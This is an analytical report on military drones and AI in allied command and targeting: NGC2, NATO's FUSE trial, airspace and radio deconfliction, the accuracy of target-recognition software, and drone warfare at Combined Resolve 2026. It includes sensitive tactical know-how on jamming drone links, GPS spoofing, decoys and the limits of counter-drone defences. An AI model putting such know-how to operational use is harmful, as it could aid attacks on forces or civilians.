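In September 2009, a German colonel near Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers. American jets provided live video and dropped the bombs, which killed many civilians. Most of the legal and political consequences fell on Germany, whose officer had given the order. Germany paid victims' families. German prosecutors investigated the colonel and closed the case without charges, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found Germany's investigation adequate.

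NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement sets a formula for sharing the cost of damage to civilian property in an exercise. Visiting nations that are jointly responsible pay equal shares, and a host nation that isn't responsible pays half of one share. If a stray shell did €70,000 of damage to a farm and A, B and C were all responsible, each would pay €20,000 and the host €10,000. Lawyers would probably argue about whether B is responsible because its software ranked the target. The formula doesn't apply to war damage.

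### Rules for a three-nation swarm

The British Army said a key part of the 2026 Army Warfighting Experiment was getting the three countries to agree on rules for what a swarm is allowed to do. The project team compared the swarm to a soldier who needs clear orders on what is allowed before acting. The Army didn't publish the rules or report whether the countries had agreed on them.

These rules are harder to write for a drone swarm than for a soldier because a programmer has to turn each one into something a computer can check. For example, "Don't fly too close to the village" has to become a boundary on a map, with a minimum height and an instruction for what to do if the drone loses its satellite signal.

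If Britain allowed its drones to follow a vehicle into the village and Australia did not, the designers of a mixed swarm would have two main options. They could apply the strictest rule to every drone, which is simple, but each new ally could then only reduce what the swarm may do. Or they could give each drone its own nation's rules, and the software would have to hand the pursuit from an Australian drone to a British one at the boundary. Each nation would stay within its rules, but an Australian commander might reasonably ask whether Australia was still taking part in the pursuit. The 2026 experiment probably didn't test this, since the three nations flew in turns.

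### Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army's answer to the problem of separate systems is Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. It replaces older systems that each served one function, such as artillery, supplies or airspace, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The U.S. Army's *NGC2* divides it into four layers, which a drone's sighting of a tank would pass through roughly as follows:

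- The transport layer consists of the radios, satellite links and other networks that carry the sighting.
- The infrastructure layer is the hardware that hosts the software. Major General Patrick Ellis, who led the division that tested NGC2, calls it the integration layer, because the different feeds come together there.
- The data layer cleans, tags and synchronises the sighting, so that every program can use the same record.
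- The application layer contains the programs that soldiers see. One might show which guns can reach the tank, and another how many shells they have left.

This avoids much of the copying between systems that makes allied fire missions slow, but a mistake in the shared record reaches every program.

At Project Convergence Capstone 6 in July 2026, the US Army's 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 with an armoured brigade, a brigade of wheeled Stryker vehicles, parts of its helicopter and supply brigades, and a multinational brigade. Borgeson (2026), in *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, says the multinational brigade combined Canadian, Australian, British and New Zealand troops with an American battalion, and calls it the event's first live multinational manoeuvre. British and Australian troops had already taken part on the ground at Capstone 5, so the new element was presumably that they formed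 a brigade.

The published accounts don't specify who commanded the brigade, what authority the allied governments delegated, or whether the allied troops used NGC2 themselves or received its information through liaison officers. These details would show much more about coalition command than the list of participating countries does.

In AFCEA's *The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says*, Ellis reported that the division took less than four minutes to process a target. At that rate, a headquarters would have to work on up to five targets at once to meet NATO's requirement of 1,500 a day. He also said one leader saw a 60% increase in the "volume of fires". His wording suggests that this leader was being fired on, perhaps as part of the opposing force. Ellis gave no baseline, and more firing doesn't necessarily mean more hits. He called the system "ready but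 not done", and the army plans to give it to the headquarters of I Corps next.

In September 2025, an internal US Army memo called an early NGC2 prototype "very high risk", BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. "We cannot control who sees what," the memo said, according to *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army*. An army needs that control if it shares drone video with a coalition. The army responded that it had mitigated several of the risks, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. By August 2026, every application had to go through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before joining the system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). These measures address faulty or malicious software, but governments must separately decide which Canadian officers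 may see which American information.

### FUSE and machine translation for command systems

NATO can't order 32 members to buy one system, so it is trying to connect the ones they have. Its main demonstration in 2026 was FUSE (Federated Unified Sensing and Effects), held at the Ādaži base in Latvia from 28 to 30 October, at the end of two weeks of experiments at Ādaži and Sēlija. One strand tested a "digital backbone" of networks and data services, another tested Next Generation Targeting, and a third linked sensors and weapons to counter drones. For the backbone, a hydrogen-powered airship provided ground surveillance and relayed data.

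More than 30 countries and 100 companies took part, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*. The scenario involved almost 400 drones, swarms, cross-border incursions and electronic warfare, London Loves Business reports. In one test, participants tried to intercept a drone flying from Lithuania into Latvia, according to bb.lv's *Дроны-перехватчики уже дежурят на границе Латвии* (2026).

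Such an interception raises the same issues as the strike on the farm, but with less time to settle them. In *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* (Rozouvan, 2026), Brigadier Chris Gent says that after an acoustic sensor detects a drone, somebody has to decide where the raw data goes, process it, pass it to the neighbouring country and respond in time. Gent wanted to hold NATO's first such test between at least two nations by the end of 2026. It isn't clear whether the interception at FUSE was that test.

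NATO also used FUSE to try using AI to connect different command systems. Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* describes this approach as an alternative to standardisation agreements. The allies' trouble with ASCA makes such an alternative appealing.

Suppose one country's system labels vehicles as friend, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile, while another country's has only friend, unknown and hostile. Translating "suspect" as "unknown" would deprive the receiving army of a warning, while translating it as "hostile" would make a doubtful sighting look like an enemy. An AI model can use both systems' manuals and some sample messages to propose which fields match, but people still have to decide how to translate "suspect".

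NATO could have an AI model write a conversion program, which engineers would test and then leave unchanged. This could save them months of work. Alternatively, a model could translate each message as it arrives. This would work better with a system that nobody had prepared for, but it has the same drawback as using language models to translate ASCA messages. The public accounts of FUSE don't include which method NATO tried or how many messages were converted incorrectly.

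NATO is still pursuing common standards. SAPIENT, a British-developed common language for sensors, jammers and command systems, linked more than 70 systems in earlier trials, according to Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems*. Engineers used it again in Latvia in August 2026, and it is going through NATO's multiyear approval process. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO Allied Command Transformation, told journalists in November that AI lets different weapon systems communicate but does not make standards entirely obsolete, according to Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*.

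Vandier said in Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* that NATO already has the technology but lacks the ability to share classified data on a large scale. Even if translation software can turn a French message into a Polish one, the French operator still needs permission to send it.

### Keeping drones, shells and aircraft apart

A strike also needs a clear path through the air. Airspace staff separate users by place, height or time. They can reserve a corridor for helicopters, assign drones a range of heights, or keep aircraft out of a zone until the guns have finished firing.

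Laga (2026), in *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace*, describes a plan that an American helicopter task force wrote for an exercise in Germany. It uses three colours:

- Green means that no helicopters are due, and small drones can fly from the ground up to 500 feet (about 150 metres).
- Amber means that drones have to stay to the side of the helicopters' planned corridors.
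- Red grounds all small drones, and is for emergencies or sudden changes of mission.

The US Army prefers fixed procedures like these to directing each aircraft by radio, because an enemy may jam the radio. An infantryman with a drone needs to remember only three colours. The plan is weakest when there is a sudden switch to red, because the staff then have to reach every drone operator, possibly through jamming. The task force planned to test this against an opposing force in April 2026.

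Shells mostly fly well above small drones. Without air resistance, a shell fired 20 km at an angle of 45 degrees would climb to 5 km and would be below 150 metres only within about 150 metres of the gun or the target. Air resistance changes these figures, and a flatter shot stays low for longer, but the pattern is similar. Small drones are therefore mainly at risk near the guns and over the target, where reconnaissance drones often fly. Larger drones and aircraft can also be hit in between, so the gunners tell the airspace staff how high the shell will climb, and the staff move the aircraft or delay the shot.

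Allies also have to agree on how to measure height. The American colour plan uses height above the ground, but STANAG 4586 defines altitude as height above sea level. Over ground 200 metres above sea level, a helicopter told to stay above 1,000 feet (305 metres) could be only 105 metres above the ground, in the middle of the drones' airspace, if its crew measures from sea level.

### Keeping radios from jamming one another

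Friendly forces' radios can interfere with each other. Many small drones use the 2.4 GHz band, which is 83.5 MHz wide. If each video link takes up 20 MHz, only four fit without overlapping, so a fifth drone nearby has to share a channel or use another band. Staff therefore assign frequencies by place and time, as they do with airspace, and visiting armies need the host nation's approval.

Jammers are a bigger problem. If nation C switches on a jammer to protect its howitzers from enemy drones, it may also cut the link to nation A's drone, which is watching the howitzers' target. To prevent this, staff keep a list of frequencies that friendly jammers have to avoid, including distress channels, the force's own important links, and enemy channels that friendly forces are listening to.

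The list helps only if each ally reports what it uses and updates the entry when its drones change frequency to escape jamming. Sensors can help find conflicts by showing that two signals overlap, but somebody still has to decide which nation must switch off. In January 2026, a soldier in Hawaii used a portable sensor that fed information about radio signals into NGC2, according to Calibre Defence's *NGC2*.

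### One shared network or several national ones?

The main argument for a single network is speed. A Shahed attack drone flies at about 50 metres a second, so if a warning takes a minute to pass from one national system to another, the drone flies 3 km in that time. The same delay matters little for a howitzer firing at a parked headquarters, so the case for one network is much stronger in air defence than in most artillery missions.

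Separate national networks are better for secrecy because an intruder in a shared network may reach every member's data, rather than starting with only one nation's. Governments also worry about what their partners reveal. In *OIA 2025 5338 Project Convergence Capstone 5*, its response to a request for its reports on that exercise, the New Zealand Defence Force withheld some parts to avoid making other parties less willing to entrust it with information.

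A single fault in a shared network can also blind the whole coalition. National networks can have the same weakness, as allied gunners found when each country's artillery depended on one gateway for its ASCA messages. Two networks that look separate may also rely on the same company. Palantir supplies NATO's Maven Smart System, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). It is also Anduril's partner in the common data layer for NGC2, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). A flaw in software that both systems use could affect both at once.

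A shared network also raises a question of sovereignty, because whoever runs it largely sets the conditions for joining. David Meyer, a US Army official quoted by Borgeson, says the first thing his staff now ask about a new sensor is "does it talk to NGC2?" This is a sensible way to buy equipment for one army, but an ally that wants to fight beside an American division may have to adapt its own equipment to a system it doesn't control. The ally would also need a way to command its forces if the United States stayed out of a war.

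European governments are pursuing several projects to link battlefield sensors. Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test* that one led by the French company Thales passed a live test with eight nations, and lists it among several such efforts alongside NATO's own. Having several projects reduces dependence on any one supplier, but creates more networks that somebody will have to connect.

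National servers like those in the 2026 swarm experiment may be a reasonable compromise, because each country keeps its own data and passes on what its allies need. Vandier thinks AI could help select the useful information and mask the rest. But it could also mask something the gunners need, such as how old a sighting is. Allies could reduce this risk by agreeing on the minimum information to send with every target: its position, the likely error in that position, the time of the sighting, who identified it, and any limits on what others may do with the information. They could also agree to release some reports automatically, such as those of attack drones heading for a border, and have a person release the rest.

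## How reliable have the machines been?

Exercises have produced many examples of breakdowns and lost radio links. A drone's software can also mistake a lorry for a tank. The evidence on recognition comes mostly from laboratories and from Maven, the American targeting platform, because armies seldom publish how often their software was wrong. Accounts of exercises also tend to mention single failures without the number of flights, so outsiders can't work out a failure rate.

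### Heat, dust and batteries

The temperature at Fort Irwin reached 50.5°C in July 2026 during Project Convergence Capstone 6, according to a British newspaper report cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The lithium-ion batteries in drones and other robots performed poorly in the heat. A drone also malfunctioned in an early test.

DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes soldiers' problems with overheating. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett found that Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone overheated if he flew it too long while looking for targets. He had to keep it moving, probably because a moving drone gets more air over its battery and electronics than a hovering one. Anduril acknowledged the problem, gave the soldiers a "cheat sheet" for handling it and said it was working on better cooling. Meanwhile, soldiers dunked T-shirts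 in ice and laid them over hot equipment. The Perimeter 8, a water-cooled hybrid-electric drone, worked by day and by night, so engineers can evidently solve the problem, though a cooling system adds weight.

Weight limited how long the drones were available, even when they didn't break down. On their first day, scouts tried to carry the case for one small attack drone and 11 batteries up to an observation post. The load exhausted them, so they settled on two batteries, and the drone could be used only until both were flat.

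The soldiers also flew the drones much shorter distances than the manufacturers advertise. Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half of its listed range of more than 12 miles (19 km), partly because other aircraft needed the airspace and the drones could fly only for short periods. The advertised range may still be accurate.

Soldiers and manufacturers disagreed about some of the faults. A corporal said that another drone, the Rogue 1, took up to 10 minutes to assemble and had a 30-second "buffer". Its maker, Teledyne FLIR, called the reported delay "suspect" and said it had had very little time to train the operators. The division had kept company staff out of the training area so that its soldiers would fight without their help, which made it hard to distinguish a faulty drone from a mistake by its operator. The army needs to know which it was to decide whether to improve the drone or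 lengthen the training.

Digital logs could settle such disputes. The army's evaluators compare soldiers' complaints with data from the equipment, but they concentrated on the new command network, NGC2. The soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones weren't connected to it or that they didn't know whether they were. By August, the evaluators had no results to share.

Heat and wind had also caused trouble at the first Project Convergence, in Arizona in 2020. Temperatures reached about 49°C, aircraft tyres burst on the runway, and crosswinds prevented flying on many days, according to C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure*. On the last day, with reporters watching, the army missed two targets. A shell from a prototype long-range gun made a hole right next to one of them but didn't explode.

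In a similar failure in 2024, Army Times' *The robots are coming* reports, a ground robot fired a rope of explosives to clear mines, but the charge did not go off. Both times the explosive failed after the newer technology had apparently worked.

### Lost links and jamming

The other miss in 2020 happened because a network connection failed. A Gray Eagle drone had identified the target and ordered a second drone to drop a gliding bomb, which the Gray Eagle was then supposed to guide over the army's network. The account doesn't mention any jamming. The army was using a network meant for a single brigade and had particular trouble connecting equipment on the ground with aircraft.

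During the same exercise, the army cut the time from sensor to weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, according to C4ISRNET. As the miss shows, that figure is little evidence of reliability, because the link still has to last until the weapon arrives.

A jammer breaks a link by transmitting on the drone's frequency. Whether the jammer succeeds depends on how strong its signal is at the receiver compared with the operator's. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a drone 4 km from its operator and 1 km from an equally powerful jammer receives the jammer's signal 16 times as strongly as the operator's. Drones therefore tend to lose their links near the enemy, where they are most useful.

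At Capstone 6, the opposing force's jammers made the video "wonky" until the soldiers flew their drones higher, out of range. Height also helps when a hill blocks the signal, but a drone high above a ridge is easier to see. The scouts came from the plains of Colorado and were not used to such high ridges. When they lost a link, they sometimes carried the antenna up a hill to restore it. One of them, Specialist Christopher Frank, admitted this "might not be the smartest thing", presumably because it could reveal their position. He also said his team had had no crashes at Fort Irwin since it began using that antenna.

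A Shadow reconnaissance drone kept its connection when the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies, Hürriyet Daily News reports. This is encouraging, but it was only one attempt, and the report doesn't give the jammer's power, its distance from the drone or the length of the attack. Shield AI, which manufactures the V-BAT drone, says its product "excelled against active jammers" at Capstone 5 in 2025, according to Defence Blog's *V-BAT drone proves resilient in US Army combat test*.

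Even a well-documented success would soon be out of date, because a drone that gets through jamming one day may fail against new jamming two days later. At Capstone 5, army units took less than 24 hours to request, develop and deploy new software for electronic attacks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army evaluates several evolving electronic warfare concepts at Project Convergence*.

In 2024 the US Army jammed its own frequencies at Project Convergence, and a friendly drone swarm fell out of the sky. A technology adviser told Army Times that switching on a function that manages Wi-Fi routing solved the problem. The incident shows that one fault in a shared network can bring down every aircraft in a swarm at once.

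### Five vehicles under attack in South Australia

TORVICE, the AUKUS trial of ground robots in 2023, focused on these weaknesses. It ran from 4 September to 5 October and used two British Viking robots, an American Jeep and two Ford Raptors with a US Army autonomy system, according to Savage (2024). The vehicles were unarmed but represented self-driving launchers and other robots on long-range strike missions, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command.

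The vehicles drove missions such as checking a route while Australian scientists attacked them in three ways. Electronic warfare can cut a robot's radio link, and a laser can dazzle its camera. Attacks on position, navigation and timing drown out or imitate satellite signals such as GPS.

Imitating a satellite signal, known as spoofing, can be more dangerous than blocking it. A robot can detect that it has lost the signal and stop, but if it accepts a false one, it may keep driving into a minefield. Spoofing a drone can also send artillery fire to the wrong place, because the software calculates the target's position from the drone's own.

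Software can look for signs of spoofing, such as unusual signal strength or inconsistent positions. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tested this idea on about 158,000 observations from a drone and about 69,000 from ground robots. The satellite data helped reveal attacks, but the stealthier an attack was, the more it resembled normal reception. A robot therefore needs a second source for comparison, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, but the laser attacks at TORVICE threatened cameras.

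The governments have described TORVICE's aims but not its results. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* mentions "a large number of missions" but not how many the vehicles completed, how far they strayed from their routes or which attack stopped them most often. Failures would have been useful, because the trial was meant to find weaknesses. As with the AUKUS drones, the secrecy is understandable, but it means the trial provides no public evidence that the robots can withstand such attacks.

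### How well does the software recognise tanks?

Reports from exercises contain very few examples of recognition errors, partly because people did much of the recognising. At Capstone 6, some drones could track a target automatically, but soldiers identified targets by looking at the video. In 2020 the army used recognition software that it had trained on more than 3.5 million images of tanks and other vehicles, but officials acknowledged that their AI was brittle, meaning that small changes could make it fail.

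Image-recognition errors usually occur because the images differ from those used in training. In a collection of articles from the Modern War Institute (2026), Jules Hurst gives the example of a Google program that recognised vehicles on the road but made startling errors when the vehicles were upside down.

Vehicles in a war often look different from the photographs used to train recognition software, because crews add cages and netting and explosions blow off turrets. At Capstone 6, one platoon put sunshades over its Bradley fighting vehicles to hinder drones. Software trained on pictures of uncovered Bradleys might not recognise them, which could protect the platoon from hostile drones but put it in danger from allied ones.

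Vehicles are harder to detect from a distance. In the pictures used for *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), a tank fills only about 0.02% of the image. In a 12-million-pixel photograph, that is a patch about 50 pixels wide and 50 high. If branches cover half of it, the software has little to work with. Snow changes the background, and rain blurs the tank's outline. Infrared cameras can help at night because they show differences in temperature, but at certain times of day a parked tank may be as warm as the rocks around it.

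Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured the effect of camouflage. They trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of seven of those types, including the Leopard 2 tank and two self-propelled howitzers. The scores are average precision again, here out of 100 and averaged over the vehicle types, so naming the wrong type lowers them:

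| Test pictures | Trained without camouflage | Artificial camouflage added to training |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Branches and other foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |

For the last column, the researchers used an AI image editor to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. Simply drawing black bars across the vehicles also raised the camouflage score, to 62.6, so part of the improvement came from training on partly hidden vehicles, even if they looked unrealistic.

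Most of the photographs behind these scores were close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicles clearly visible, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The scores are not the percentage of tanks found. Confusing similar types is a serious problem for allies, since confusing a Leopard 2 with a Russian T-90 means confusing a friend with an enemy. A drone high above a wood would also struggle to find the vehicle.

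The quality of the video matters as well. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a general-purpose program could sort 289 pictures of vehicles, taken from three videos filmed in Ukraine, into categories such as truck or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, so an army that tested it only on the third would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the second. The program had no special training for the task, so a military system should do better. But somebody had already found the vehicles and cut them out of the video, which made the task easier.

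Decoys cause a different kind of error. If software labels an inflatable tank "tank", it has matched the shape correctly but given the commander a false target. In September 2026, the opposing force at Saber Junction, an 11-nation exercise in Germany, set out inflatable vehicles to distract an American brigade's reconnaissance drones, according to DroneXL. DroneXL published its account as the exercise began and doesn't report how many drones the decoys fooled. Infrared cameras may expose an inflatable decoy because it is cold, unless the enemy has put a heater inside.

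### What is known about Maven

The best-known comparison of software with soldiers is from a 2024 Bloomberg report, whose figures Nordot repeats. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Maven software did so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. It is hard to know how far these figures apply elsewhere without the pictures used or the number of false alarms. The figures are also out of date, because the developers have had more than two years to improve the software.

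Maven's earlier record was uneven too. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a 2026 book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says that the success rate of models used in Afghanistan fell from 70% there to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The software also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the Americans gathered more satellite images in 2022 and had the models retrained overnight, after which the models began to find tanks on the way to Kyiv.

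Newer figures for Maven don't seem to be public. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of the programme, mentions models that "meet or exceed" human performance in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, but gives no numbers. The agency has also started to accredit models after checking their accuracy and reliability. It had approved two when MeriTalk published *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, which gives no scores for either. Maven may well recognise tanks better than soldiers do by now, at least in some conditions, but outsiders can't check.

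### Why half the alarms can be false

A single accuracy figure can hide the most important kind of error. Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, of which 20 are tanks and the rest are cars, tractors, sheds and rocks. The software finds 90% of the tanks and wrongly flags 2% of everything else:

| | Flagged as a tank | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other objects | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |

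The operator gets about 38 alarms, and slightly more than half of them are false. The software is unlikely to misidentify any one object, but other objects outnumber tanks 49 to 1.

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of drone-detection software, uses two measures that would show this. The miss rate is the share of real targets that the software overlooks, here 2 out of 20, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are wrong, here about 52%. Accuracy, the share of all objects labelled correctly, would be almost 98%, but a program that never reported a tank would also score 98%.

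This may explain why two accounts of Maven's first months seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the software was about 80% accurate a week after its trials in combat began in 2017. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, says that more than half of its early detections were wrong, and that special forces in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it. Both could be true if the 80% was the share of objects that the software recognised. The accounts may also describe different places and models.

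The proportion of false alarms depends on how common tanks are in the area the drone is searching. With only two tanks among the 1,000 objects, the same software would produce about two correct alarms and 20 false ones. In a tank column's assembly area, nearly every alarm would be correct. A test on a range full of armoured vehicles therefore makes the software look more useful than it would be over ordinary countryside.

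A second look can greatly reduce false alarms. In the 2024 AUKUS trial, one drone searched and another took sharper pictures of what the first had found. If a second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep about 16 of the 18 real tanks and all but eliminate the false alarms, leaving about 0.4 of the 20. Two drones with the same software would probably do worse, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. For example, an inflatable tank could fool both.

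### Five reliable steps in a row

Recognition is only one step in a strike. The drone has to stay in the air, its link has to hold, the software has to find the target, the fire mission has to reach the guns, and the shell has to explode in the right place. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all five work is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so almost one strike in four would fail. For the whole strike to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to work about 99% of the time.

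The two misses in 2020 are consistent with this, since the network caused one and the shell caused the other. Testing each part separately would not have shown how often the whole chain works.

Backups improve the odds considerably. If the force can retry each step once, and the second attempt is as reliable as the first and independent of it, each step works 99.75% of the time and the whole chain almost 99%. This is a good argument for cheap spare drones and more than one route through the network.

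In practice, failures often share a cause. Extreme heat affects every battery on the same afternoon, and one jammer can cut the video, the satellite signal and the message to the guns. When failures coincide, the average success rate can be higher than 77%, because the failures affect fewer strikes. But nearly everything, including the backups, then fails on the same day, and an enemy with jammers can try to choose when that happens.

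### What a drone does when its link fails

Engineers or operators decide in advance what a drone should do if it loses contact. The main options all have drawbacks:

| Response | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | It may fly out of the jamming and reconnect | It needs to know its position, and may lead the enemy to its operator |
| Wait in the air | A short interruption may end by itself | It uses up the battery, can overheat and is easy to shoot down |
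| Land | It gets out of the way of other aircraft | The enemy may capture it |
| Continue the mission | It can still finish its route or search | Nobody can call it off or correct a mistake |

Designers can combine these, for example by having a drone wait 30 seconds and then return. Some of the drones at Capstone 6 returned by themselves. A ground robot can simply stop where it is, but in a lane through a minefield it would block the tanks behind it.

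Other units need to know which response to expect. A drone that turns for home may cross a corridor reserved for helicopters, and allied troops may mistake it for an enemy drone. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* points out that the word "autonomous" can mislead commanders. They may overestimate how well a drone will work under jamming if it is labeled autonomous but depends on remote control.

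Greater autonomy would largely solve the problem of lost links, because a drone that can navigate, search and attack by itself needs a link much less. The British Army, quoted by The Canary (2026), writes that AI-powered swarms can help get around jamming. An article from the Modern War Institute proposes giving drones a machine-readable version of the commander's intent (the desired result and the main tasks) so they can carry on if they lose contact.

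However, recognition errors do more damage when drones can attack without an operator's approval. In the example with 1,000 objects, an operator with a working link can take the time to check the 38 alarms and reject the 20 false ones. If the link is gone and the drones are allowed to attack whatever the software flags, those 20 errors could lead to 20 strikes on tractors, ambulances or allied vehicles.

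The software on board is often weaker, too. A headquarters can run large models and compare several sources, while a small drone has one camera, a small computer and a limited battery. Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the Pentagon has been developing (Bateman and Manson). Part of the difficulty was fitting the software to many different aircraft.

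The sensible level of autonomy therefore depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A jammed drone that keeps searching and stores its pictures for later can do little harm, but one that attacks on its own can do much more. Manson reports that American planners would accept more errors at sea, in an area that civilian ships had had time to leave. There are few such areas on land, and fewer still in a coalition, because tanks from several allied armies may be driving through the same woods, some under the netting that lowered the score in Stein's experiment by 26 points.

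## What happens when the enemy is free to fight back?

An opposing force looks for the machines' weak points and exploits them at the worst moment, whereas heat and dust stop machines at random. That makes free play a harder test than a demonstration, which organisers can rehearse until every link works. The enemy may hide, jam the radios just as the tanks set off, or attack the drone operators instead of the drones. Brigadier Karen Peek, whose British brigade took part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, said that a trained opposing force with freedom to act made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

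### How an exercise scores a hit

The two sides don't fire live ammunition at each other, so the organisers need another way to decide who would have been killed. US training centres mainly use lasers. Each weapon has a laser transmitter, each soldier and vehicle carries sensors, and a sensor records a hit when it detects a beam. This suits a tank gun, which the gunner has to point at the target anyway.

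Most drones, and most weapons for shooting them down, don't work with the laser system, according to the U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aerial Systems (C-UAS) Training and Implementation at the National Training Center*. An observer at the California center therefore has to be present wherever a drone might attack, collect the details and decide what would have happened. Observers also judged drone attacks in Germany, where a pilot had to fly the drone up to a vehicle or hover close enough above it for them to count a hit, according to Korabelov.info's *Exercises*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

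In war, the warhead might not explode, a cage might stop it, or a modified tank might survive the hit, as some in Ukraine have done repeatedly. Counting every close approach as a kill therefore probably overstates the drone's effectiveness against heavily armoured targets. The rule can also understate its effectiveness, because a pilot who hovers so an observer can see the drone gives the crew below more time to shoot than one who dives.

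When scoring exercises, observers may give drones too much credit for attacking and too little for directing artillery. An article in Small Wars Journal criticises training rules that require six guns and more than 100 rounds to destroy one armoured vehicle, because a drone watching the shells land lets gunners correct their aim at once. The article's ideal of "one shot, one kill" is too optimistic for ordinary shells, but the complaint is reasonable.

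### Combined Resolve, April and May 2026

Combined Resolve is a US Army exercise at Hohenfels in Bavaria. In spring 2026 it tested the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division, known as Greywolf, from Fort Hood in Texas. About 3,500 American troops took part. The brigade faced the battalion that plays the enemy at Hohenfels full-time, reinforced by drone crews from the 412th Nemesis, a Ukrainian unit with long experience of fighting Russia. The battalion also had its own new drone company, which flew FPV drones for reconnaissance, according to the U.S. Army's *Eerie Company*. The Ukrainians may therefore not have scored every drone hit.

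The best figures come from the brigade's commander, Colonel Michael Ziegelhofer, and six of his officers, who wrote about the exercise in Military Review, a US Army journal. According to Centrum.cz's *Nemesis proti Greywolf*, which summarises their article, the enemy used drones to make contact more than 750 times in about ten days. In the first three days, drones caused about 70% of the brigade's losses, either by striking or directing artillery. Units seldom publish such numbers about themselves, but officers who want better equipment have some reason to stress the danger.

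The 70% is the drones' share of the losses. It doesn't mean that the brigade lost 70% of its vehicles.

According to Centrum.cz, the drones' share of losses had fallen below 30% by the end of the third day, although the enemy kept up the pressure. (The 70% must then be an average over the three days.) El Español's *Operadores ucranianos de drones asombran al US Army en un ejercicio* (2026) places the fall in the days that followed. The timing matters because the Ukrainians changed sides on the sixth day. A fall before then would suggest that the Americans had learned to protect themselves, while a later fall might only mean that the best pilots had stopped attacking them. The share can also fall because other losses rise. If drones cause 70 of 100 losses in one period and 70 of 250 in the next, their share drops from 70% to 28% even though the brigade is worse off.

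Loss counts also have to allow for the rule that returned "destroyed" vehicles to play. Once an observer had confirmed a kill, the vehicle drove to the rear and later rejoined the battle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone regiment ‘decimates’ 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team*. LB.ua's *бійці 412 полку СБС Nemesis на навчаннях у Німеччині перемогли військових США* (2026), which also summarises the Wall Street Journal's report, says the drones hit vehicles so quickly that the organisers had to send them back in as "new units".

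Returning "dead" crews to the exercise makes sense for training, because a crew "killed" on the first morning would otherwise learn nothing for the rest of it. But 30 kills could then mean 30 different tanks, or ten tanks killed three times each. The rule also helps the side with the tanks, because a real brigade would have to fight on the tenth day with only what remained after the first nine.

The brigade's jammers and other counter-drone equipment protected areas up to 2 km across, but the equipment had to stand still to work and move forward in stages, so vehicles lost their cover when they drove on. It was also practically useless against drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which have no radio link to jam. The brigade relied mostly on hiding, spreading out, varying its routes and leaving a position before shells arrived. Ziegelhofer and his officers estimated, without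 measuring it, that field skills and training make up about 60% of a brigade's defence against drones.

Hiding made it harder for crews to communicate and keep track of friendly units. They switched off the system that shows those units on a map, used their radios less and disconnected satellite links so that the enemy couldn't locate them by their transmissions. Resupply took twice as long as planned because the enemy hunted along the supply routes.

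Networks such as NGC2 and ASGARD depend on units transmitting. A brigade that stops transmitting to survive can't send every sighting to an ally's guns, and the staff who clear artillery fire would no longer know exactly where the brigade's vehicles are.

### A company commander's reply

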